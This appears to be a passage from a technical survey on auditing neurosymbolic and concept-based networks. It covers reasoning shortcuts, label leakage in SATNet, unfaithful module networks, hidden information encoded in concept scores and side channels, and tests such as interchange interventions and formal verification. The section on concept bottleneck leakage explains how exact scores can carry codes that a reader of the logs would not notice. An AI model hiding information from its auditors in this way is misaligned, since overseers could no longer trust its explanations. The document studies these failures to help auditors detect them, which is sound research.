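Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts and separate information about style, such as slant and thickness. If the first network labeled both 3 and 5 as "4", the second would lack the information needed to draw the right digit. Reconstruction therefore rules out mappings that merge two digits, but not those that only rename them. In the example with 60 mappings, it would not rule out the 36 that give each of the four digits a different name.

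On the 16 digit pairs, reconstruction alone left every concept score at 0.1 or below. It also lowered DeepProbLog's answer score from 85.1 to 79.8 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3. Reconstruction is impractical for tasks like BDD-OIA because whole street scenes are much harder to reconstruct than digits.

Reading objects separately is easy when they are already in separate images. In a street scene, another system must first find the objects, and its mistakes carry over to the concepts. The 2026 overview lists four remedies tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and typical examples, and none of them removed all the shortcuts.

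If the network has only renamed its concepts, for example by consistently labelling an 8 as "4" and a 4 as "8", an auditor can correct the names after training by comparing the concepts with a few labelled images. This doesn't work if the network has merged two concepts, because the distinction between them is lost.

### Networks that show their uncertainty

When nobody can remove a shortcut, the network's probabilities could at least show which concepts it affects. If the training data do not distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, a high probability for either is unjustified. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the sets of concepts that fit the data equally well. Ordinary systems do not do this and are usually very confident about badly grounded concepts.

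DeepProbLog's usual design makes it hard for a network to express uncertainty about which reading of its symbols is right. Suppose the task is to tell whether two bits differ, and an image shows a 1 and a 0. A network that is unsure whether its 0 and 1 are swapped should give 50% each to "1, 0" and "0, 1". But if it treats the two bits as independent, each has a 50% chance of being 1, and all four combinations get 25%. Two of these, "0, 0" and "1, 1", give the wrong answer, so expressing the uncertainty would make the network less accurate. Training therefore pushes it towards one of the two readings.

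The bears method avoids this by training several concept networks and rewarding them for finding different groundings. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for these two concepts but high confidence for green lights, which the networks classify the same way. Five to ten networks are usually enough, though training them takes more compute than training one. NeSyDM, a newer method, trains a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. In experiments, it identified concepts on unfamiliar data at least as well as bears, and its confidence was at least as accurate.

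Neither method repairs the concepts, but both help people identify which explanations to distrust and which concepts to label first. Using bears to choose which concepts to label corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than using DeepProbLog's own uncertainty. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### SATNet and the leaked labels

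In 2019, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues presented SATNet, a logic layer that learns its rules from examples. In one test, it solved 63.2% of unseen Sudoku puzzles presented as images of handwritten digits. It seemed to have learned both the rules of Sudoku and the meaning of the digits without being told either.

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that the training program had accidentally supplied the meaning of the digits. The program compared SATNet's output with the correct solution in all 81 cells, including those already filled in by the puzzle. SATNet passes these cells through unchanged, so the comparison gave the image network the correct label for each digit image. When Chang and colleagues excluded these cells from the comparison, the system could not learn to recognize the digits, and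 accuracy fell to 0% in all ten runs. The logic layer could still learn Sudoku: when SATNet received the digits as symbols, it solved 97.6% of boards, and the same change made no difference.

The rules of Sudoku cannot determine which digit each image represents, because a finished grid stays valid under all 362,880 ways of renaming the nine digits, such as exchanging all the 3s and 7s. That information can come only from the correct digits for the cells that the puzzle left empty.

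Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, found a way to use this information. They first sorted the unlabelled images into nine groups by appearance and trained the image network to recognise the groups. They then trained the system to learn the rules and match each group to a digit, using only the cells that the puzzle left empty. The system solved 64.8% of boards, compared with 66.5% in their tests of the original with leaked labels, and read 98.9% of the given digits correctly. Without the pre-training, it read 11.6% correctly, about the same as guessing.

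The method depends on good initial groups. It failed in the four of ten runs where the initial sorting was less than about 88% accurate. Handwritten digits are easy to sort by appearance, but concepts such as "road clear" probably are not.

The two papers also disagree about how unstable SATNet is. Chang and colleagues found that eight of ten runs failed completely even with the leaked labels. Topan and colleagues first reproduced the failures, then traced them to a bug in the gradient calculation and to the way the program returned its predictions for the given cells. After they corrected both, training was stable.

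SATNet's success had looked like good evidence of symbol grounding because the task seemed to require it. An auditor who relied on the 63.2% score would have credited the system with an ability that came from the labels. Checking the source of the training signal was more informative than the score. Removing the leak made SATNet fail obviously, but a reasoning shortcut is harder to notice because the answers stay correct.

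### When the rules are learned too

SATNet learns its rules in training and stores them as a matrix of numbers, so it is not a fixed module in the sense used here. An auditor therefore cannot assume that it follows the rules of Sudoku. Learned rules also allow many more shortcuts, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives an example in which a network has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data includes pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but none in the opposite order. Suppose the network reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learns to subtract the second value from the first. For the three kinds of training pairs it returns 0, 0 and 1, which are correct if 1 means "odd". For an even digit followed by an odd one it returns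 −1, which isn't a possible answer. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, but the network still gets every training answer right. Labelling the concepts can correct them but may leave the rule wrong.

The overview also cites 2025 work by Stein and colleagues on a similar failure in language models. The models were asked to solve a task by naming concepts in the input and writing a program that uses them. They sometimes named concepts that did not match the input and still got the right answers.

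## Information that goes around the fixed module

The rules in a logic layer can be correct while the concepts that reach them are wrong. Information can also bypass a module: a learned component next to it may do the module's work, or a value may carry more information than its label indicates. Researchers have studied the first kind of bypass mostly in neural module networks and the second mostly in concept bottleneck models.

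### A counter that does its neighbours' work

A neural module network answers a question by connecting small networks, called modules, in the order set by a program. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds and counts the dogs in an image, picks out and counts the black ones, and checks whether the two counts are equal. Each module is named for its job, such as find, filter or count, but most modules are trained only on final answers. The program describes the reasoning faithfully only if every module does the job it is named for.

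*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the task of deciding whether a sentence correctly describes two images. The researchers supplied the programs themselves, so no error could come from translating the sentence into a program. An object detector proposed 36 boxes per image, and each module gave every box a probability. For "find dogs", the boxes around dogs should get high probabilities and all others low ones. Experts marked the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples, and the researchers used these annotations to calculate the modules' F1 scores. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a suitable box.

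The next experiment changed only the counting module. The most flexible version weighted each box's visual features by the box's probability and passed the results through learned layers. The simplest version added up the probabilities, so three boxes with a probability of 1 gave a count of 3. Replacing the learned counter with the plain sum raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 68.4%. This comparison is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of what a fixed module does for an auditor. Faithfulness also rose under two other methods of averaging the scores, from 0.11 to 0.21 and from 0.39 to 0.48.

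The learned counter hurt faithfulness because it received the contents of the boxes as input and could identify the objects itself. In one example, the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, yet the counter returned the correct number, three. When the answers are already right, training does little to correct the find module. The plain sum has no weights to adjust and does not take the image as input, so if it returns 2 when the answer is 3, the loss can fall only if the earlier modules raise their probabilities.

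It is less clear that the sum helped because it was fixed. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a counter with fewer than 300 learned weights, which allows for overlapping boxes but doesn't receive the visual features. It was as faithful as the sum (0.28) and slightly more accurate (69.6%). The counter's inputs therefore seem to have mattered more than whether it had learned weights.

Even with the sum, faithfulness stayed far below 0.89. The sum adds up the boxes' probabilities, so 20 boxes at 5% each count as one dog, the same as one box at 100%. Several overlapping boxes around one dog can also count as several dogs. The network can therefore reach the right total with the wrong boxes, which is similar to a reasoning shortcut, where a network gets the right answer using the wrong concepts.

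### Words that give away the next step

A module can also do another module's work because of the text it receives. Language models represent each word in context, so in "red car" the activations for "car" may also encode "red". The find module can then look for red cars directly, leaving the filter module nothing to do. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of such systems, gives the example of "red objects left of the cube", where a module named "left" may learn to find objects that are both red and on the left.

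Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words a module was not supposed to read. Separately, they pre-trained the find and filter modules on another dataset with labelled objects. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Counter and training | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layers | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter without visual features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
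| Small counter, restricted words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, pre-training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter, both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version was about four times as faithful but 2.5 points less accurate, and an auditor still could not rely on its intermediate steps. The steps were much better for common objects than for rare ones, with an average score of 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

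### A module that answers directly

The same team built a module network for questions about written passages, with an extra module called extract-answer. This module is designed to bypass all the other steps and read the answer straight from the passage. When a program uses it, the other modules get no training on that question. Removing it reduced the faithfulness error from 9.5 to 6.9, but also reduced performance from 63.5 to 60.8 F1.

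Removing a module can also make things worse. Suppose a question asks for the longest touchdown in a football report. The program should find all the touchdowns and then pick the longest. Without a module for picking the longest, the find module has to do both. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules, the error score rose from 6.5 to 8.4.

Supervising the outputs of some modules improved faithfulness without reducing performance. In a network trained with some example programs, the error score fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

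The evidence is mixed on whether faithful networks, in which each module does its own job, cope better with new combinations of steps. In three such tests on images, the more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. In a test on text, a network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" was tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its performance from 32.3 to 78.3 F1. An auditor therefore can't rely on good generalisation instead of checking the modules.

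### Older and newer module systems

The first module network for questions about images let even more information bypass its modules. According to Berlot-Attwell, it combined the modules' answer with that of an LSTM that saw only the question, and it often gave plausible answers that had nothing to do with the image. By contrast, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner uses fixed implementations for most steps of the program and learns mainly to recognise properties such as colour and shape. Berlot-Attwell credits it with perfect traceability but considers it less flexible, since its operations can't change with experience. That traceability covers the steps of the program, but the system could still misidentify the properties it has learned to recognise.

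Nobody seems to have repeated the counting experiment on a newer model. The nearest equivalent is *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023), a study of ViperGPT, which answers questions about images by writing Python programs that call five modules. One module, BLIP-2, is a general model that can answer many such questions by itself. On several benchmarks it outperformed the whole system or accounted for most of its performance. Yet ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2, so it must be able to reach many answers by more than one route. The program shows when ViperGPT calls BLIP-2, but a program that passes it the whole question would explain as little as extract-answer does. The study measured accuracy and robustness but, unlike Subramanian and colleagues' work, did not score the modules' intermediate outputs.

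### How a score can carry more than its name

In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a second network, the label predictor, turns those scores into an answer. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with examples such as using "bone spurs" to grade arthritis in X-rays. Unlike most logic layers, these models usually learn from labelled concepts, so training directly penalises wrong concept scores. The label predictor receives only these scores, not the image, but it is learned, so it can respond to any detail in them.

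Suppose a computer stores each score in 8 bits, which allows 256 values between 0 and 1. If scores above 0.5 mean yes, 128 values mean yes and 128 mean no, so the choice among those 128 values can carry seven bits of other information. A common test for these models uses photographs of 200 bird species. If 100 of the species have black wings and 100 don't, the "black wings" score could take a different value for each species and still be right about the wings. The label predictor could then identify the species from this score alone.

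A reader of the log would be unlikely to notice such a code, because the neighbouring values 229/255 and 230/255 both appear as 0.90 at two decimal places. The concept loss is also nearly the same for both. If the wings are black, it is 0.108 for the lower value and 0.103 for the higher one. Training is unlikely to find a perfect code like this, so seven bits is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Many models store scores in 16 or 32 bits, which leaves more room for hidden information.

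*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a simpler example. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts don't distinguish them. But if the concept network scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, the label predictor can identify the animal from the two scores. The explanation would be "fur and tail present" in both cases.

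### Leakage with and without an incentive

How much information leaks depends on how the two networks are trained. Joint training uses one loss for both the concepts and the final answer, which rewards the concept network for passing on anything that helps the label predictor. Sequential training first trains the concept network without the final answers, then trains the label predictor on the concept network's scores. In independent training, the label predictor is trained on the true concepts and receives predicted scores only when the system is in use.

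In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) compared the three training methods on grading arthritis from knee X-rays. They gave each model only one of ten concepts at a time and compared it with an oracle, a predictor given that concept's true value. A model that passes on only the concept should do about as well as the oracle. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have carried much more information than the concept. The independent models' errors stayed within 0.06 of the oracle's on every concept.

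Leakage can occur even when the concept network is trained without the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts contain no information about this, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

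This happens because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its "is a 4" score may be slightly higher, though both are close to zero. The scores preserve part of the layout of the original images, which the label predictor can use.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two. Those two agree half the time, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third concept, and a model without it can only guess, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, but a network given the true values of the two labeled concepts scored 75%.) The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of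 its two concept scores also partly revealed the third concept, although all three were independent in the data.

Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unlabelled slot that could have represented the missing concept. The slot did not reliably do so, and the two labelled scores still leaked information. Removing correlations between concepts during training did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other.

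### Passing on only yes or no

The obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. Models that do this have "hard" concepts, while models with "soft" concepts pass on the exact score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard concepts as an ad hoc bottleneck that ordinary soft models lack.

Rounding removes hidden codes from single scores, but many yes-or-no values together can still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by meaningless random rules and used these as concepts. With one such concept, a label predictor told odd from even 55.8% of the time using the hard (yes-or-no) value and 59.2% using the soft score. With 100 concepts, the figures rose to 78.3% and 92.4%. A predictor's success is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are relevant,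 even if it uses only hard values.

Models with hard concepts also tend to give less accurate final answers than the best soft ones. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of this gap to predicting each concept separately, which can't rule out impossible combinations such as fur with scales. Their model instead predicts the concepts one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones. The table shows their results on the 200 bird species. The first column shows how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once.

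| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training with little weight on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in order | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model usually named the species correctly but almost never got every concept right, so its species predictions can't have depended only on correct concepts. The last model was nearly as accurate without that problem. However, the hard models trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may explain part of the difference.

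Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of these models, that a person can correct a concept and get a better answer. Changing "fur" from 0.90 to 1 deletes any extra information encoded in the exact score. Havasi and colleagues found that jointly trained soft models got worse as they received more true concept values, whereas hard models improved.

When important concepts were missing, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no values, which restored most of the lost accuracy. People could still correct the named concepts effectively. A second small network can predict the side channel's values from the named concepts alone, which lets a user switch the channel off. An auditor at least knows that the extra information passes through the side channel. But the bird model's channel had 100 values, and eight are enough to identify any of 200 species, so the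 channel could carry the whole answer.

### Measuring leakage

Several recent measures compare the information in predicted concepts with the information in the true concepts. If the predicted "fur" score gives more information about the species than the true answer to "does it have fur?", the difference counts as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and measures how much better the second does. It gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it recognise men.

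Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. Their measure followed the expected trends, mainly on synthetic data, but its stability depended on the classifier they used for the estimate. Auditors should therefore be careful when comparing leakage scores from different studies.

These measures can also miss a bypass completely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much extra information about the answer each predicted concept carried in four designs. The scores were 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing needs to leak through the concepts, and the resulting near-zero score would make it look like the safest choice.

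### The case for leaving some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating all leakage because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and proposes achieving this by training the model to answer well when it receives the true value of every concept.

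This is a reasonable standard for a doctor who wants to work with a model and correct it. It is less useful to an auditor, because a model can respond well to corrections and still base its uncorrected answers on information the concepts don't show. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Incomplete concepts do seem unable to fully explain why the right answer is right. But an auditor needs to establish that the model's own answer follows from its concepts, and if nothing leaks, it does, even when the answer is wrong.

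### Whether a fixed reasoner stops the leak

A hidden code is useful only if the label predictor can decode it. Fixed rules can't learn to do this, so replacing the predictor with them should limit leakage. In the cat and dog example, suppose that under the rules an animal with fur and a tail is equally likely to be either. If "fur" scores 0.91 and "tail" 0.89, the probability of both is 0.81, and a probabilistic logic layer gives 0.405 each to cat and dog. Swapping the two scores gives the same output, so the code is lost. The X-ray results support this argument. The independently trained predictor learned only from true concepts, so it couldn't learn a code, and it gained almost nothing from the extra information in the scores.

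The argument fails if the concept network is free to change what the concepts mean. Fixed rules can't adapt to a code the network invents, but the network can still learn to output whatever concept values make the rules give the right answer. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, point out that when the task is to tell whether two digits have an odd sum, a network that labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 always leads to the right answer, even under a fixed rule. Systems with fixed rules therefore still need concept labels or well-chosen tasks to ensure that the concepts keep their intended meanings.

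A learned layer after the fixed module can recover the code. In the driving example, a "red light" score of 0.90 gave a 0.92 probability of stopping, and a score of 0.95 would give 0.96. The car stops either way, but a later learned layer can distinguish the two probabilities. A multiplier that accepts fractions has the same weakness. Given 324.001 and 87, it correctly returns 28,188.087, and later layers could use the digits after the decimal point for any purpose. Rounding to whole numbers, or to "stop" or "go", removes this extra information.

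A bypass defeats the argument, because the information no longer has to pass through the module. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a model whose label predictor adds up the concepts and one unlabelled side value, each with a readable weight. If the side value contains the answer, the predictor can ignore every concept. An auditor could then easily read the formula without learning where the answer came from. The trainable shortcut around Dietz and Klakow's calculator made the same kind of bypass possible.

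A simple reasoner can make a model depend more on its side channel. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is true. The two concepts together determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can express it. If a side channel supplies a value z that is 1 when both are true, the sum c₁ + c₂ − 2z is correct in all four cases. A more complex predictor could have done without the side channel. Designers who choose a fixed rule because it is easy to read may therefore make the model rely more on the side channel, which nobody can read.

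Debot and Marra measure this dependence by replacing the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the image, then counting how many answers stay the same. Existing models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, and penalizing changed answers during training reduced this substantially. The measure needs a large test set. If 60% of answers stay the same on 1,000 images, the true share could be from about 56% to 64%. (Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, but their formula yields the wider range.) An unchanged answer shows only that the concepts would have been enough to produce it. The side channel may still have produced the answer while it was on.

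## How to test whether a module makes a network auditable

An auditor can run experiments like Debot and Marra's, which replaced a side channel's value, on any network with a fixed module.

### One test for each question

For a multiplier inside a language model, the four audit questions lead to four tests.

1. Module: run the multiplier by itself on every input it accepts, or prove it correct. Two numbers below 1,000 make a million pairs, which a computer can check in moments. Two ten-digit numbers make far too many, so a larger multiplier needs a proof.
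2. Inputs: write down the correct operands and operation for a set of questions, and compare them with the values the multiplier receives.
3. Influence: replace the multiplier's result with another number and see whether the printed answer changes to match.
4. Bypass: switch the multiplier off and count how many answers are still right.

The first test needs only the module. The other three need access to the network's internals, and the auditor has to repeat them whenever someone retrains the network.

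### An invented audit of 1,000 sums

In an invented example, an auditor gives the model 1,000 multiplication questions. The multiplier receives the right operands in 980 of them. When the auditor replaces the multiplier's result with a different number, the printed answer changes to match in 900. With the multiplier turned off, the model still answers 400 correctly.

The 980 correct inputs show that the input mapping nearly always works on questions like these. If the auditor picked the questions at random, the true success rate is probably between 97% and 99%. It could be much lower for questions worded differently. The 20 errors may have a common cause, such as commas in long numbers. The auditor can also use these 20 cases to test whether the model bypasses the multiplier. The multiplier received the wrong operands, so it almost certainly returned the wrong product. If the model still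 printed the right answer, it must have got it another way.

The 900 successful replacements show that the module's result can determine the answer. But in an ordinary run, the model's own layers may also compute 28,188, and then the auditor can't tell from the answer which route produced it. For the other 100 questions, the auditor should check what the model printed. The correct product would mean that the model overrode the multiplier, while a garbled version of the planted number would point to a fault in the output mapping. The choice of planted number also matters, because a model might override 7 as the product of 324 and 87 but use 28,198.

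The 400 answers that stay correct without the multiplier show that the model can bypass it on those questions, though it may not do so while the multiplier is on. The 600 failures are weaker evidence that the model can't bypass it on the rest, because switching off a module can produce activations that never occurred in training, and later layers may fail for that reason alone.

The auditor should also record each question's results on all the tests, because the totals don't show how the results overlap. For at least 300 questions (900 + 400 − 1,000), the answer follows the multiplier even though the model can also answer correctly with it off. The best evidence that the multiplier produced the answer comes from questions where the operands were right, the answer followed the replacement, and the model failed with the multiplier off. Given only the totals, there could be 480 to 600 of these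 questions.

### Swapping values between two runs

The interchange intervention is a more systematic version of the third test. It is a form of patching in which the auditor copies a value from the model's run on one question into its run on another. Suppose the first question is 324 × 87 and the second is 512 × 46. If the auditor copies the first operand of the second question into the first run, the model should print 44,544, which is 512 × 87. If the auditor instead copies the multiplier's result from the second run, the model should print 23,552, which is 512 × 46.

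*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the proposed procedure give the same output. If they always agree, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it is a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changes inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory.

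In a network without a fixed module, the researcher must first find where the network stores each operand. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated, so even a perfect score would mean nothing. Most researchers therefore allow only linear mappings. That may be reasonable in practice, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained large language model that stores such a value non-linearly, although some small networks do. With a fixed module, the designers have already decided where each operand goes, so the auditor has no mapping to choose. This makes a good score much more convincing, at least for the values that enter and leave the module.

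A network can score perfectly even when part of its computation bypasses the module. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose one part outputs 3x + 2, two others output x and −x, and the network adds all three. The last two cancel, so every answer is right, and swapping the first part's value between runs always has the predicted effect. But if the auditor takes the output of only the x part from a run with x = 5 and copies it into a run with x = 1, the answer changes from 5 to 9.

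To catch such cases, Gupta and colleagues also swap values outside the proposed circuit and check that the output doesn't change. An auditor could test a built-in calculator the same way, by keeping its result and replacing the activations of the layers beside it with those from a different sum.

### Correcting concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people can replace a concept's value to correct the model as well as to test it. A radiologist who sees the model mistake an image artefact for a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new grade. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert with a program that looked up the true concept values. For knee X-rays graded on a four-level scale, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. For bird photographs, the program had to correct several groups of concepts before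 accuracy improved much. No radiologists took part, and the researchers say that only careful human studies could show whether a radiologist and a model do better together.

A useful test is to replace a concept's value with the true value and see whether the model's error falls, as it should if the value matches the concept's name. One jointly trained model that gave little weight to the concepts failed this test. Its error rose slightly, which suggests that the values had come to mean something else.

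Corrections may not work well even when the concepts are accurate. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, although accuracy without corrections was similar. They could not explain why. A linear layer is easier to read, but an auditor can't assume that a model with a simpler predictor will respond better to corrections.

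### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also check whether their tests give the right verdict by running them on networks that implement a known program. Tracr compiles such networks, but they are too unusual for this purpose because most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore built InterpBench, a set of 86 transformers trained to follow the compiled circuits with weights like those of ordinary networks. They trained the main models until, on the validation data, every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no swap outside it changed the answer. When they dropped the second requirement, parts outside the circuit affected the output.

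Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare five automatic circuit-finding tools. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied on circuits people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. A faster method called edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

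The results also depended on how the researchers switched parts off. Only parts of the known circuit affected the output when the researchers replaced a part's activations with averages, but other parts did too when they used zeros. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but also that zeros are widely considered unreliable. In the invented audit, the count of 400 might therefore change if the auditor switched the multiplier off differently.

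InterpBench's models are very small and each does only one task, so a tool's success on them doesn't show that it will work on a language model. If a tool fails even on these models, though, it probably won't do better elsewhere.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva used the same training technique to test whether networks with different algorithms can be told apart by their activations. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate, and scored how similar their activations were. Networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. An auditor could use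 this method to compare a trained network with a compiled one without first working out what the trained network does.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests language-model agents as automated auditors. Its benchmark measures how well they explain what each of 163 labelled components does across 84 circuits.

### What a proof about a network covers

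Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tested. This is difficult because someone has to state the required behaviour mathematically. Even a rule that is easy to write in English, such as "the car must slow down at a stop sign", would require defining a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody can do.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second trained network define it. If g is a network that recognises stop signs and f is the one that drives the car, the property becomes

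if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x.

A proof of this property guarantees that the car slows down whenever g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign half hidden by a branch, the proof doesn't cover what the car does. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

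They ran 2,200 verification tasks on tiny networks with one to three hidden layers, most with 5 to 35 neurons per layer. For traffic signs, they proved that every tested network classified a sign correctly whenever the second network detected that sign. They think the low resolution of the images, 16 by 16 pixels, made this possible. An auditor should check how often the second network detects the sign, because if it never does, the property is automatically true. The verifier found counterexamples to the other two traffic-sign properties in every case. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples to all three properties, except in one task that ran out of time.

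Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify a network together with its logic layer. A compiler can turn the rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications, so standard tools can treat them as extra layers of the network. Take the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose a tool shows that small changes to an image keep the probability of "red light" between 0.85 and 0.95 and that of "pedestrian" between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability of stopping is then at least

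1 − (1 − 0.85)(1 − 0.1) = 0.865

so the car stops for every such image. In general, finding the exact limits can require checking every combination of lowest and highest values, and each extra concept doubles the number of combinations. The new method calculates slightly wider limits much faster. It never certifies an unsafe case, but it may fail to certify a safe one.

The fast method lost very little accuracy compared with the exact calculation. For sums of five handwritten digits, it certified 76.7% of cases when each pixel could change by up to 0.001, while the exact calculation certified 78.3%. The fast method also checked whether small changes to real dashcam images could make two networks break the rules about braking. It certified 96.8% of images for changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel, 82.6% for 0.0001, 6.2% for 0.0005 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually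 do, even the largest of these changes is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

The certificate also doesn't cover grounding. In the dashcam test, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, and the other chooses whether to brake. If the first misses a red light and the second accelerates, their outputs break no rule. The certificate would show only that they keep making this mistake when the image changes slightly.

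### Addition circuits checked part by part

Researchers have examined some small trained networks closely enough to compare each part with a written algorithm. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) does this for a one-layer network that adds numbers. The network was about 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For example, it gave 555 + 446 as 901 instead of 1,001. The researchers could explain this rare error because they understood how the network worked.

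In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, and included many extra examples with long carries. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors on a million questions. The models write answers from left to right, so they must resolve all the carries before they write the first digit. A column that adds up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the columns add up to 9, 9 and 13, so the carry from the 13 passes through both 9s, giving 1,003.

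All 27 accurate models that could add contained the parts this algorithm needs, in positions where those parts could perform their functions. In a five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 of 152 parts they had identified and replaced the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random parts instead. In a harsher test, they kept the identified parts and replaced the rest with values from different questions, and the model retained 62%.

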